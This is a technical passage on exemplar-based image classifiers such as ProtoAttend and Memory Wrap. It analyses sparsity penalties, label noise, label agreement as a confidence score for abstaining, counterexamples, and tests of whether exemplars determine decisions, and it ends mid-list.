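| | Sparsemax | 94.42% | 4 | 11 |
| | Sparsemax with penalty | 94.47% | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST | Plain network | 99.70% | – | – |
| | Softmax | 99.66% | 365 | 1,648 |
| | Sparsemax | 99.69% | 2 | 5 |

Each store holds 32,768 images, roughly 3,300 per class. On Fashion-MNIST, the softmax model needs 2,702 exemplars to reach 95%, so its mix must be close to an average of the whole class. Even if a person could look at all of them, they would learn more about what sandals look like in general than about why the network classified this picture as a sandal.

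Most of the reduction in the number of exemplars comes from sparsemax. On CIFAR-10, sparsemax reduces the 95% count by a factor of about 119, and the penalty reduces it by a further factor of 4. On Fashion-MNIST, the factors are about 246 and 5.5.

The smaller step may still matter more to the person reading the explanation. Arık and Pfister show the three heaviest exemplars for several CIFAR-10 photographs. Without the penalty, these three hold between 22% and 53% of the weight, and less than half in six of the seven examples. With the penalty, they hold between 61% and 100% in the five examples shown. A display of three pictures would thus leave out most of the weight behind a typical decision made without the penalty, but only a small part of it when the penalty is used.

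Accuracy falls slightly, but it is hard to say exactly how much. Sparsemax with the penalty scores 0.71 percentage points below the plain network on CIFAR-10 and 0.27 below it on Fashion-MNIST. Arık and Pfister report no repeated runs, so we don't know how much these figures would change with another random start. Each version also had its own training schedule. On CIFAR-10, the softmax model trained for 625,000 steps with an initial learning rate of 0.0035. The sparsemax model without the penalty started at a rate of 0.0015 and trained for 905,000 steps, about twice as long as the version with the penalty.

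The choice of test images also adds uncertainty. With 10,000 test images and an accuracy of 92%, the standard error is about 0.3 percentage points. The difference of 0.18 points between the two sparsemax models on CIFAR-10 is 18 images, and the gain from the penalty on Fashion-MNIST is 5 images, both too small to mean much. The full drop of 71 images on CIFAR-10 is more likely to be real. It is almost two standard errors of the difference if the two networks make their mistakes independently, and more if they tend to misclassify the same images.

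Sparsemax itself reduced accuracy most on text. On DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, accuracy fell from 98.20% with softmax to 97.74% with sparsemax, while the 95% count fell from 225 to 4. If Arık and Pfister used the full standard test set of 70,000 entries, sampling error is too small to explain the drop, though a difference in training could. On census records, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, sparsemax with the penalty reduced the count from 12,419 to 7 and accuracy from 85.64% to 85.41%.

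These results suggest that a few exemplars can replace thousands while lowering accuracy by well under one percentage point. We can't tell from them whether using four exemplars lowers accuracy more than using sixteen.

### When the penalty is too strong

A large entropy-penalty coefficient, λ, makes training settle on a few images too early. At the start, the encoder has learned nothing, and the weights may be spread over all 1,024 candidates in the batch, with an entropy as high as log 1,024, or 6.9. With λ = 0.1, the penalty then adds as much as 0.69 to the loss, and the network can remove all of it by giving one arbitrary candidate all the weight. It can do this without learning anything about the images, whereas the classification loss falls only as the encoder improves. With λ = 0.0003, the same collapse would reduce the penalty by only 0.002.

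The network may then fail to recover, because a sparsemax decision with a single exemplar sends no gradient back through the weights. Arık and Pfister describe the same problem: when the model has to decide from a few exemplars before the encoder has learned properly, it typically performs much worse. They tried coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1 on Fashion-MNIST with softmax and plotted how the 95% count changed during training, but they give no accuracy figures for these runs.

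Even when training succeeds, one or two exemplars can make a worse explanation than four or five. Arık and Pfister noticed that very short lists of exemplars sometimes contained images that looked less like the input, and they suspected that the network had overfitted to features that separate the classes but mean little to people. For one leopard image from Animals with Attributes, the only exemplar was another leopard. Its coat seemed relevant, but they thought a lone exemplar should have resembled the input more closely.

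A single exemplar's peculiarities also cannot average out. If the output layer misclassifies that stored image by itself, it misclassifies the input too. Label agreement becomes less informative as well, since with one exemplar it can only be 0 or 1.

### The same trade-off in later classifiers

The closest recent measurement comes from a classifier that also attends to whole training images. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, store 2,000 randomly chosen training images and compute their weights with softmax. The network updates its weights 24 times for each input, in the manner of a Hopfield network. In place of Arık and Pfister's penalty, the training loss contains

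| (average entropy of the weights) − log K |,

where K is the desired number of exemplars. This term pushes the entropy up when it is too low, so it discourages a collapse onto one image. It constrains only the average over a batch, however. If half of the inputs used one exemplar and the other half used nine equally weighted ones, the average entropy would be exactly log 3.

Kim and Ha began with an encoder that had already learned from ImageNet, and trained it on the new images before adding the store. They report these results on CIFAR-10, with the spread over repeated runs:

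| Target K | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96.17% ± 0.24 |
| 3 | 96.69% ± 0.25 |
| 5 | 96.72% ± 0.12 |
| 7 | 96.73% ± 0.25 |
| No target | 97.37% ± 0.17 |

Accuracy is almost the same with three, five or seven exemplars, and about half a point lower with one. Removing the target number altogether raises accuracy by about 0.7 points, or by almost a full point if measured against the 96.39% that Kim and Ha's main comparison gives for the default setting of K = 3. They don't report how many exemplars the model used without a target, so we can't tell how many more exemplars the gain required.

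Their measurements also support the warning about very short lists. LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, was 0.550 between inputs and exemplars with K = 1 and 0.540 with K = 3. The difference is small but exceeds the spread between runs. A second measure of visual difference was also lower with K = 3.

Evidence from learned prototypes is less direct, because a learned prototype usually stands for a part of an object and serves many inputs. On ImageNet, Dubovik, Struski and colleagues (2025) compared their classifier, SIDE, with InfoDisent, an earlier one that uses all 768 of its prototypes in every decision. InfoDisent classified 81.4% of the test images correctly. SIDE reached 82.6% with an average of 8.6 prototypes per decision and 81.6% with 6.9, while the plain network reached 83.4%. SIDE was thus more accurate than InfoDisent with shorter explanations, but it also had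 more prototypes to choose from and a different loss. SIDE's two versions make a fairer comparison, and the one that used 1.7 fewer prototypes on average was a full percentage point less accurate. Accuracy also fell steeply at first when Dubovik and colleagues cut the connections between prototypes and classes, and they had to train the network further to recover it.

Cutting the number of exemplars to one can affect accuracy very differently on different data sets. In *ProtoSolo*, Peng, He and Chen (2025) modified ProtoPNet so that each class score depends only on the best-matching prototype of that class. Accuracy fell from 79.2% to 72.4% on 200 bird species but rose from 86.1% to 87.4% on 196 car models. Their own classifier, which compares whole feature maps instead of small patches, reached 74.9% on birds and 89.5% on cars. Several other methods scored above 82% on birds, but none in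 the main comparison did better on cars. Perhaps one view identifies a car model more often than one feature identifies a bird, although Peng and colleagues don't test this.

*OPAL* (2026) describes a classifier with 1, 3, 5 or 10 learned prototypes per class. Moderate numbers gave the best trade-off. With ten, most prototypes still matched informative parts of the image, but a few matched regions of little relevance or the background.

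In these systems, accuracy changes little with the number of exemplars or prototypes when there are several, but it can fall noticeably as that number approaches one. A designer who can show three to five pictures therefore has little reason to show only one.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

Arık and Pfister's coefficients are a rough guide to the range worth trying. For the animal photographs, where the encoder was already trained, they used 0.000001, eighty times less than on CIFAR-10. There is no reason to expect a value from one data set to suit another, so it is better to start from the number of exemplars that people will see:

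1. Set a limit, for example five exemplars for 95% of the weight in nine out of ten decisions. Schlinge and colleagues likewise judge the quality of learned prototypes from the five most active ones, since an explanation usually shows only a few.
2. Train the sparsemax model several times without the penalty. This shows the normal spread in accuracy and how far the lists are from the limit. On a simple task like MNIST, they may already be short enough.
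3. Continue training from one of these models with a range of coefficients, such as 0.00001, 0.0001 and 0.001, and then try values in between. The encoder already works at this point, so an early collapse is less likely. Tune the learning rate for each coefficient, or a poor rate may look like a cost of sparsity.
4. Measure accuracy and exemplar counts on separate validation images. Use the full store, because the counts may differ from those in small training batches.
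5. Choose the smallest coefficient that meets the limit, and repeat the run with other random starts. If accuracy falls by more than the application can tolerate, allow more exemplars.
6. Compare the exemplars with those of the model without the penalty. If they look less like the inputs, the lists are too short.

The share of the weight in step 1 also determines how much the hidden exemplars could matter. Suppose the displayed exemplars together put "boot" 2 points ahead of "sneaker". If they hold 95% of the weight, the hidden ones would have to put "sneaker" ahead by more than 40 points on average to reverse the decision. If the displayed ones hold 50%, an average of more than 4 points would be enough.

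Short lists are often incomplete in this sense. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) seeks explanations that logically guarantee the predicted class, and describes nearly all of the original ProtoPNet explanations as misleading or optimistic by this standard. Guaranteed explanations were much longer for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This is a reason to limit the typical number of exemplars with the entropy penalty instead of setting a fixed number, so that difficult images can have more.

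Training can also adjust the coefficient automatically. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, take a finished language model and reduce the number of connections in its attention, subject to a limit τ on its prediction loss:

minimise (expected number of connections) subject to (prediction loss) ≤ τ.

A multiplier on the prediction loss enforces the loss limit, τ. While the loss is below τ, the multiplier shrinks and sparsity has more influence. If the loss rises above τ, the multiplier grows until predictions improve. GPT-2 had an original loss of 3.48, and with τ set at 3.50, only 0.22% of its possible connections remained active. OLMo, a model with 7 billion parameters, had an original loss of 2.25, and with τ set at 2.29, 0.44% remained active.

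An exemplar classifier could use the same scheme, with the entropy in place of the number of connections. The designer would then choose an acceptable loss instead of a coefficient whose units mean little. The limit should probably apply to the loss on validation images rather than training images, because image classifiers often reach almost zero loss on the images they were trained on. The scheme would still need testing on images, since Draye and colleagues used random on-off gates instead of sparsemax and studied connections between words.

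### Training with wrong labels

Limiting the number of exemplars may also help when many training labels are wrong. Arık and Pfister replaced some of the CIFAR-10 training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones. They compared a plain network, a network with dropout (which randomly switches off units during training), and ProtoAttend with sparsemax and the penalty. They tuned each method's settings on a separate validation set.

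| Wrong labels | Plain network | Dropout | ProtoAttend | Best penalty coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 77.47% | 78.99% | 80.04% | 0.0003 |
| 60% | 71.27% | 72.15% | 74.67% | 0.0005 |
| 80% | 57.02% | 56.76% | 60.50% | 0.0015 |

ProtoAttend is ahead by 1 to 3.5 percentage points. These are again single figures without repeated runs, but in every row its lead over the better of the two alternatives is at least twice the standard error from sampling.

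Using fewer exemplars can help even when 80% of the labels are wrong. ProtoAttend doesn't need many exemplars because it mixes their values, not their labels, and a stored frog labeled "truck" can still have the value of a frog. A classifier that let exemplars vote with their labels would need many of them, since a single exemplar of the right class would have only a 20% chance of carrying the right label. Among a hundred such exemplars, about 20 would have the right label and about 9 would have each of the wrong ones, so the right class would usually win.

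The wrong labels harm the network during training, when it can memorise them one by one. Arık and Pfister attribute ProtoAttend's advantage to sparse attention, which draws the information for a decision from a small subset of the training images. This presumably makes memorising harder, since the network can reproduce a wrong label only by finding a few candidates whose values lead to it, and the candidates change at every step. With 80% wrong labels, the plain network trained for 15,000 steps and ProtoAttend for 108,000, which fits this explanation and suggests that ProtoAttend could learn for longer before the wrong labels began to harm it.

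The best coefficient for the sparsity penalty rises fivefold between 40% and 80% wrong labels. Arık and Pfister take this as a sign that sparsity becomes more useful as noise increases, since a stronger penalty does more to limit memorising. But a larger coefficient may also be needed just to keep the exemplar lists equally short. On clean data, the classification loss falls almost to zero, so even a tiny penalty can have an effect. With 80% wrong labels, even a network that identified every image's true class and matched its probabilities to the exact noise rate would have an average cross-entropy of about 2.26. The resulting gradients are much larger, so the same penalty has less effect. Arık and Pfister don't report the exemplar counts from these runs, which would help to distinguish the two explanations.

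They also do not report results for softmax or for sparsemax without the penalty. Some of the advantage could therefore come from basing decisions on exemplars at all, or from the three-part loss, rather than from using few exemplars.

Noisy labels also make the explanations harder to read. If the network chooses its exemplars by appearance, about four in five would be mislabeled in the noisiest case, even when the prediction is right. A display for such a model should show each exemplar's recorded label next to the class the network assigns to it.

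## Reading the exemplars to spot unreliable predictions

When most recorded labels are right, they help a person judge a single prediction. If a classifier calls a picture a boot and all its exemplars are boots, there is less reason for doubt than if half the weight is on sneakers. Arık and Pfister express this as a number, the label agreement:

C_i = Σ_j p_ij · [y_j = ŷ_i].

Here p_ij is the weight of stored image j for input i, y_j is the stored image's recorded label, and ŷ_i is the class predicted for the input. The bracket is 1 if y_j and ŷ_i match and 0 if they don't.

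The six exemplars in the previous section have weights 0.42, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.03. If the third and fifth are sneakers and the others are boots, a prediction of "boot" has a label agreement of 0.42 + 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.80. The classifier could still predict "sneaker", because it mixes the exemplars' values and not their labels, and label agreement would then be 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

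Arık and Pfister grouped the Fashion-MNIST test images by label agreement and found much higher accuracy in the groups with high agreement. Few images had low agreement, and the classifier tended to get those wrong. However, a label agreement of 0.80 does not mean that 80% of such predictions are right.

High agreement is weaker evidence that a prediction is reliable. If the earlier reading of the published figures is right, wrong predictions on Fashion-MNIST have an average label agreement of about 0.85. At most about 30% of them can then have an agreement of 0.5 or less, since a larger share would put the average below 0.85. Most wrong predictions would therefore have exemplars that mainly support them.

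### Declining to answer

A classifier can use label agreement to decide when to abstain, answering only when the agreement reaches a chosen threshold and leaving the other images to a person. On MNIST, ProtoAttend's error fell to 0.21% when it declined 0.45% of the images. On DBpedia's encyclopedia entries, it fell to 0.91% when the model declined 3%. Arık and Pfister chose these error rates to match the best published results they knew of, from 2013 and 2018, for classifiers that answered every time.

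We can estimate how many of the declined cases were real errors. Without abstaining, the softmax version misclassified 34 of the 10,000 MNIST images (0.34%). When it declines 45 images, about 21 errors remain among the other 9,955, so about 13 of the declined images (29%) were errors. The same calculation for DBpedia gives 31%. Both estimates assume that the abstaining models started from the accuracies reported for softmax. Label agreement identifies errors far better than chance, but the model declines more than two correct predictions for every wrong one, and most of the MNIST errors remain undetected.

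Arık and Pfister compared label agreement with three other methods. Two were Papernot and McDaniel's check for agreement among an input's nearest neighbours and Jiang and colleagues' 2018 trust score, which compares the classifier's answer with that of a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. As the model declined to classify more images, accuracy rose faster with label agreement than with either of these. The third method, a group of four separately trained networks, was more accurate to begin with and improved at about the same rate as ProtoAttend. These comparisons were already in Arık and Pfister's 2019 preprint, so they don't show how label agreement compares with methods developed since 2020.

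The comparison also omits the alternative that needs the least computation, the highest class probability of a single plain network. Arık and Pfister cite evidence that such probabilities are poorly calibrated, meaning that predictions given a probability of 90%, for example, are not right 90% of the time. But abstaining only requires a score that ranks wrong predictions below right ones, and a poorly calibrated probability may still do that.

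For the comparisons with other methods, Arık and Pfister trained ProtoAttend with softmax attention and the optional confidence penalty, L_conf. The penalty rewards weight on candidates with the input's label, so it trains almost the same quantity that later serves as the confidence score. This could make the score more reliable, but it could also remove useful warnings. For a training picture of a high-topped sneaker, the penalty reduces the weight on boots, although that weight would show that the picture is ambiguous. Arık and Pfister do not compare the same network with and without the penalty on this task.

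### Rare classes and a common threshold

Abstaining is most attractive where mistakes can do serious harm, so Arık and Pfister tried it on the skin lesions, with the idea that a doctor would check the declined cases. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), here the probability that the model ranks a random melanoma above a random benign lesion. When the model declined some predictions, it reached an AUC that they call unprecedented for a network without transfer learning or much customisation. However, the remaining images are easier for the model, so this AUC is not comparable with that of a model or a doctor who has to judge every image.

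Using the same threshold for every class may also treat the classes unequally. Suppose a store holds 90 benign lesions and 10 melanomas, and softmax gives each image of the input's class 20 times the weight of each image of the other class. A benign input then has a label agreement of 1,800/1,810, or 0.99, but an equally clear melanoma has only 200/290, or 0.69. With a threshold of 0.9, the classifier would classify the benign input but decline to classify the melanoma.

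Arık and Pfister store fewer benign images, which reduces this imbalance. A developer should still count how often the classifier declines to classify images from each class. Sending more melanomas to a doctor may be good, but the developer should choose to do so deliberately.

### Images from outside the training classes

Label agreement can also fall when an image belongs to none of the classes. Arık and Pfister trained ProtoAttend on CIFAR-10 and tested it on house numbers from SVHN, again using softmax and the confidence penalty. The score separated the two collections with an AUC of 0.838, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that in about one in six pairs of a CIFAR-10 image and a house number, the house number gets the higher score. Arık and Pfister described this result in 2019 and 2020 as on par with the best methods of the time. A person would almost never confuse a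 house number with a frog or a truck, so there is a lot of room for improvement.

An image that belongs to none of the known classes can still have high label agreement. If a house number is slightly closer to trucks than to anything else, most of the weight may go to truck exemplars, and only the raw similarity scores would show that the match is poor. Low agreement is also ambiguous, because it can result from either a foreign image or a difficult image of a known class.

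The score may be more useful for monitoring a whole stream of images. On Fashion-MNIST, rotating the test pictures reduced both accuracy and the share of pictures with high label agreement, and that share was lower still for pictures from other data sets. If 95% of images normally score above 0.9 and the share drops to 80% one week, the images have probably changed, perhaps because of the camera or the way people hold it. A developer could notice this without knowing the correct labels.

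### Short explanations make a coarse score

Label agreement can only be 0 or 1 with a single exemplar, and with two it can take at most four values for given weights. Very short exemplar lists therefore provide little information for ranking a model's predictions.

Suppose that for 9,700 of 10,000 test images, all the exemplars have the predicted label, and that 60 of these predictions are wrong. Label agreement is 1 for all 9,700, so the classifier declines only the other 300 images even at the strictest threshold. The error rate on the images it accepts can't fall below 60/9,700, or 0.62%. Softmax gives some weight to every stored image, including those of other classes, so label agreement is always slightly below 1 and raising the threshold can keep excluding more images.

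Arık and Pfister compared softmax and sparsemax, both without the confidence penalty, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, DBpedia and the census records. Softmax offered a wider range of trade-offs between accuracy and the share of inputs answered, and they consider it better suited to abstaining. The shortest explanations and the best results for abstaining therefore come from different versions of ProtoAttend.

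One way around this would be to make the decision with sparsemax but calculate the confidence score with softmax, using the same matching scores. In the earlier example with scores of 1.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4, suppose the first three images are boots and the last two are sneakers. Label agreement for "boot" is 1 with the sparsemax weights and 0.82 with the softmax weights. The softmax figure is lower because the sneakers' scores were not far below the boots'. But it also counts images that had no part in the decision, and sparsemax training gives such images no direct signal, so their scores may be less meaningful. Arık and Pfister do not test this combination.

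### Counterexamples as a warning

In Memory Wrap, La Rosa and colleagues set aside the stored images with weight zero and sort the rest into same-class exemplars and counterexamples. They sort each image by the class the network predicts for it instead of its recorded label. To get that prediction, they give the network a different random store.

The image with the largest attention weight in each group is the best one to show to a person. A counterexample also contributes to the weighted combination, so La Rosa and colleagues expect its class to be the network's second or third choice for the input.

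This method and label agreement can give different results. Suppose the network reads an input as "5" and gives weight to a stored 3 that it also reads as "5". The stored image counts as a same-class exemplar but lowers the label agreement. Displaying both the exemplar's recorded label and its predicted class would reveal the problem.

La Rosa and colleagues call these images counterfactuals, but the word usually means an input changed so that the network would classify it differently. A stored image of another class may differ from the input in shape, colour, background and position at once. It shows where the network draws a distinction, but not which difference matters.

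La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, measures the network's accuracy on SVHN with and without counterexamples, using MobileNet-v2 as the encoder. In the table, the figures in brackets are shares of the test images. The middle column follows approximately from the overall accuracies given earlier and is not in the thesis.

| Training images | No counterexample | Counterexample, but not first | Counterexample first |
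|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95.20% (18.73%) | about 68% (62%) | 35.45% (19.32%) |
| 2,000 | 97.00% (36.47%) | about 81% (51%) | 38.29% (12.06%) |
| 5,000 | 97.84% (56.88%) | about 84% (36%) | 39.79% (7.56%) |

In the first row, with 1,000 training images, the network classifies only 67% of images correctly overall. But it finds no counterexample for nearly a fifth of the images, and it classifies 95% of those correctly. This may be because unscaled cosines exclude the other classes only where the encoder separates them well.

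With 5,000 training images, declining to predict in the 7.56% of cases where a counterexample ranks first would remove about 40% of the errors and raise accuracy from 88.7% to about 92.7% on the remaining images. Declining every case with a counterexample would raise it to 97.84%, but a person would have to check 43% of the images. About half of all errors occur when a counterexample is present but does not rank first.

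La Rosa also correlates the correctness of a prediction with the number of counterexamples and with the position of the first one in the list. With 5,000 training images, the correlations are −0.46 and 0.41, so predictions tend to be less reliable when there are more counterexamples or when the first one appears earlier in the list. Both correlations are moderate, and the stronger one accounts for about a fifth of the variation in correctness.

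The number of counterexamples also depends on the length of the list. Ten counterexamples with 1% of the weight each raise the count ten times as much as a single one with 60%. The total weight on counterexamples might be a better warning, and would be easier to compare with label agreement.

### Different figures in the 2021 preprint

The 2021 preprint by La Rosa and colleagues gives different figures from the thesis for the same warning sign, a counterexample ranking first. For MobileNet-v2 with 5,000 SVHN training images, the preprint reports 49.02% accuracy in these cases, which it puts at about 10% of test images, while the thesis reports 39.79% accuracy. Neither version explains the change.

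The frequencies in the thesis are also hard to reconcile with one another. La Rosa reports elsewhere that the network assigns the heaviest exemplar to the same class as the input for 94.47% of the images, which should leave 5.5% with a counterexample in first place, not 7.56%. The estimates in the middle column and the share of errors removed are therefore rough.

The conclusion that a counterexample in first place is a bad sign does not depend on which version is right. In the preprint, it also holds for other encoders and data sets, but not equally strongly:

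| Data set, 5,000 training images | Overall accuracy | Accuracy with a counterexample first |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.68% | 49.02% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75.33% | 45.80% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.18% | 35.22% |

On CINIC-10, the network is wrong almost half the time anyway, so the warning adds less information. A developer should measure the accuracy of flagged and unflagged predictions on validation images before telling users what a counterexample means.

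### What the pictures can add

Counts and weights suggest which predictions to check. To find out what may have gone wrong, a person has to look at the exemplars.

In one example from SVHN, La Rosa and colleagues use two pictures of the same house number, one shifted sideways so that a different digit is in the centre. The model compares both pictures with the same store, so any difference in their exemplars comes from the shift and not from a new random draw. The two pictures share no exemplars, as the first picture's show fives and threes and the second's show ones and sevens.

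La Rosa and colleagues infer that the network's prediction depends on the digit in the centre and not on its neighbours. The thesis adds that stored images with dark backgrounds rank low, which suggests that shape matters more than background colour. The first inference is well supported for this pair, because the two pictures have almost the same colours and content. The second depends on one set of exemplars, and changing only the input's background colour would test it better.

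La Rosa also deliberately trained a biased model, using a training set in which the background colour of each handwritten digit strongly predicts the digit. The highest-weighted exemplars then share the input's background colour but show a different digit, so a person can see the problem at once.

The numerical warnings could miss a color bias completely. Suppose all the red training images are threes, and a new image shows a seven on red. Suppose also that the model gives all its weight to red threes and predicts "3". Label agreement is then 1, and there are no counterexamples if the network also classifies the red threes as "3". The prediction appears reliable because the bias affects the match and the answer in the same way. Inspecting only the predictions flagged by a numerical score is therefore not enough.

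This bias was easy to find because La Rosa knew about it and the colour filled the background. A hospital's scanner might leave a faint pattern in its images that is just as predictive, but nobody would notice it in a row of exemplars.

Mistakes on natural photographs are harder to interpret. Arık and Pfister show CIFAR-10 images in which the model confused aeroplanes, ships and birds, alongside exemplars from the wrong class. They suggest that visual similarity is the cause, and that more training images of the confused classes or a different loss might help. An aeroplane and a ship may both be pale shapes against blue, but they may also share a long, narrow outline, and the exemplars alone do not show which resemblance mattered.

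### Heatmaps for the exemplars

La Rosa and colleagues try to narrow this down with Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. It starts from an empty reference image, x′, changes it gradually into the real image, x, and adds up the derivatives of the class score F along the way. The contribution of pixel i is

(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt.

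Memory Wrap uses both the input and the stored images, so it can produce a heatmap for each. In one CIFAR-10 example, the network misclassifies an unusually shaped aeroplane. The same-class exemplar with the most weight is a bird, and its heatmap highlights the colours of the bird and the sky. A stored aeroplane appears as a counterexample with very little weight, and its heatmap highlights only the sky. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on colour and ignored the aeroplane's shape.

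La Rosa and colleagues use a white reference image, which weakens this conclusion. For every white pixel, x_i − x′_i is zero, so the formula gives that pixel no contribution, however the network uses it. They acknowledge that their heatmaps cannot show contributions from white pixels and that another reference image could produce different heatmaps. They chose white because it is a common background in SVHN, but many aeroplanes are white too. A heatmap that highlights the sky around a white aeroplane may reflect the method rather than how the network classifies the image.

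### Telling two explanations apart

Exemplars help to choose between two explanations only if the explanations predict different exemplars. A red three will match red threes whether the model compares shapes or colours. A red seven is more informative, because a model that compares shapes should match it with other sevens, whatever their background. Similarly, we learn little when an aeroplane in the sky matches other aeroplanes in the sky, and more from inspecting an aeroplane on grass or a bird against a clear sky.

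A few striking displays can suggest an explanation, but a test needs many images and a control. To check whether a classifier recognises aeroplanes by the sky, a developer could:

1. Select a few hundred aeroplane photographs that the classifier gets right.
2. Replace each background with the sky from another aeroplane photograph. This control shows how much the editing itself disturbs the classifier.
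3. Replace the same backgrounds with grass or buildings.
4. Compare how often the predicted class changes in steps 2 and 3, and do the same for the exemplars.

If the prediction changes after 4% of the sky replacements and 45% of the others, the background clearly affects the prediction. If only the exemplars change, the background affects the matching but not the prediction. This can easily happen in Memory Wrap because of its input path.

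Finding a bias this way does not remove it. La Rosa and colleagues warn that matching by similarity could even amplify a bias in the encoder, and they offer no remedy beyond suggestions for future work. Changing only the store is unlikely to be enough. If the biased digit classifier received a new store with random background colours, a red seven would still match red images, but these would show various digits. Label agreement would fall, making the problem visible, but the encoder would still compare colours. To fix this, the developer would have to retrain the encoder on images in which colour no longer predicts the digit.

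## Testing whether the exemplars determine the decision

Red threes displayed beside a red seven expose a colour bias only if they helped produce the answer. Otherwise, the display shows which images the classifier matched with the input but doesn't explain the decision. Some of the exemplars' influence follows from the design and can be worked out with arithmetic alone, but the rest depends on what the network learned and requires experiments.

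### What a weight of zero guarantees

Deleting a stored image with zero weight does not change the decision. The image adds nothing to the mix, and the sparsemax threshold τ depends only on the scores in the support, so the other weights, the mix and the class scores stay the same. If a decision has 16 exemplars from a store of 32,768 images, the other 32,752 could be deleted without changing it. This holds for one input at a time, since some of the deleted images may have nonzero weight for the next photograph.

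The rule provides a quick check of the software. If deleting a zero-weight image changes a prediction, the code has a bug. For example, the encoder may still be normalising each image with statistics from the other images in the batch, as it does during training.

No such rule tells us how much an image with a non-zero weight matters.

### Weight and contribution

As in the earlier bird example, an exemplar in ProtoAttend can contribute more to a class score than another exemplar with a larger weight. If two exemplars have weights 0.6 and 0.4, and would score 1 and 4 for "boot" on their own, they contribute 0.6 and 1.6 to the "boot" score.

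But the classifier chooses "boot" only if "boot" has the highest score. Suppose the same exemplars would score −3 and 5 for "sneaker". The first puts "boot" 4 points ahead and the second puts it 1 point behind, so after weighting they contribute 2.4 and −0.4 to its lead. The second exemplar provides most of the score for "boot" but reduces its lead over "sneaker". To explain why the classifier chose one class over another, it is better to report each exemplar's contribution to the lead.

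Arık and Pfister describe their exemplar counts in terms of shares of the decision, but they calculate those shares from the weights, so they are shares of the mix. Calculating contributions would require one extra pass through the output layer for each exemplar, which takes almost no compute. An interface could then sort the pictures by contribution and mark those that count against the answer.

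Memory Wrap's hidden layer rules out a breakdown into separate contributions from the input and the exemplars. Suppose a hidden unit computes max(0, x + y − 1), where x comes from the input and y from the exemplars. If both are 1, the unit outputs 1, but if either is changed to 0, it outputs 0. The output of 1 depends on x and y together, so it can't be divided into a share from each.

Integrated Gradients, the method behind the heatmaps in the previous section, would assign 0.5 to each side if it started from x = y = 0. A developer could apply it to the joined list of embedding and mix to estimate how much each half contributed to a class score. The estimate depends on the starting point, as it does for pixels.

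### The matching test

The main published check on Memory Wrap's exemplars is in La Rosa's thesis, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*. La Rosa gives the network a stored image as input and records whether the prediction matches the one for the original input. The table shows how often this happens for the exemplar with the largest weight, the one with the smallest weight above zero, and a random stored image. The encoder is MobileNet-v2, and the figures are averages over 15 runs.

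| Data set | Training images | Heaviest exemplar | Lightest exemplar | Random image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 1,000 | 84.24% | 46.46% | 11.76% |
| SVHN | 5,000 | 94.47% | 69.94% | 11.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 82.04% | 46.01% | 10.22% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 91.76% | 69.94% | 9.80% |
| CINIC-10 | 1,000 | 76.31% | 37.01% | 10.47% |
| CINIC-10 | 5,000 | 78.45% | 37.55% | 10.16% |

With ten classes, a random image should match about 10% of the time. The rate is a little higher on SVHN, probably because some digits are more common in house numbers. La Rosa concludes that the ranking by weight is reliable and that the exemplar with the largest weight is a good proxy for the prediction.

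The heaviest exemplar is a good proxy even when the prediction is wrong. The test measures whether the network treats two pictures alike. On CINIC-10 with 5,000 training images, the network classifies only 52.18% of the test images correctly, but the heaviest exemplar matches for 78.45%. At least 26% of all test images must therefore have a match despite a wrong prediction, and these make up more than half of the errors.

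A high matching rate does not show that the exemplar influenced the answer for the input. Suppose training had set every connection from the mix to the output network to zero. Memory Wrap would then be an ordinary classifier with a lookup attached. The exemplar with the largest weight would still be the stored image whose embedding is closest in angle to the input's, and a network usually assigns nearby embeddings to the same class. The matching rate could therefore be just as high even though no exemplar had any effect.

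The lightest exemplars illustrate the same point. Many of them must have very small weights, yet 70% of them match on SVHN. In about 57% of cases the network finds no counterexample, so the lightest exemplar matches automatically. If the thesis's figures are consistent, it matches in only about 30% of the remaining cases.

A plain network would make a useful control. A developer could use the network's embeddings to find which of 100 random training images is nearest to each input, then run the same test. If the nearest image matched in, say, 93% of cases, Memory Wrap's 94.47% would be no evidence that it uses its exemplars. Nearest-neighbour voting works well on a plain network's embeddings, which suggests that the control would score well.

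### Removing an exemplar

A more direct test is to remove exemplars and see whether the prediction changes, but there is more than one way to remove them. The five stored images in the earlier example have scores 1.2, 1.0, 0.7, 0.1 and −0.4, and sparsemax weights 0.567, 0.367, 0.067, 0 and 0. Suppose that the first three, each on its own, would put "boot" ahead of "sneaker" by 3, 1 and −4 points. Weighted together, they put "boot" 1.8 points ahead.

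If we delete the first image from the store and recompute sparsemax, the next two get weights of 0.65 and 0.35. "Boot" falls 0.75 points behind, so the prediction changes. If we instead rescale these two images' old weights to sum to one, they become 0.846 and 0.154, and "boot" stays ahead by 0.23 points.

Recomputing the sparsemax weights without an image shows what the classifier would have decided if it had never stored that image. If no new image enters the support, sparsemax divides the missing weight equally among the remaining exemplars, so an exemplar with 7% of the weight can end up with 35%. Rescaling the remaining weights comes closer to measuring what the removed image added to this mix, but it produces weights that the classifier would never compute. Researchers who report such a test should say which method they used.

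Near-duplicates cause a further difficulty. If one frog disappears from a large store, a very similar frog may take its place. The prediction then stays the same although the first frog supplied most of the original mix. To deal with this, a developer could:

1. Choose 1,000 test images and record each prediction and its exemplars.
2. Delete the exemplar with the largest contribution, recompute the weights, and repeat until the prediction changes.
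3. Run the same procedure with an exemplar chosen at random from the support at each step.
4. Compare how many deletions the two procedures need.

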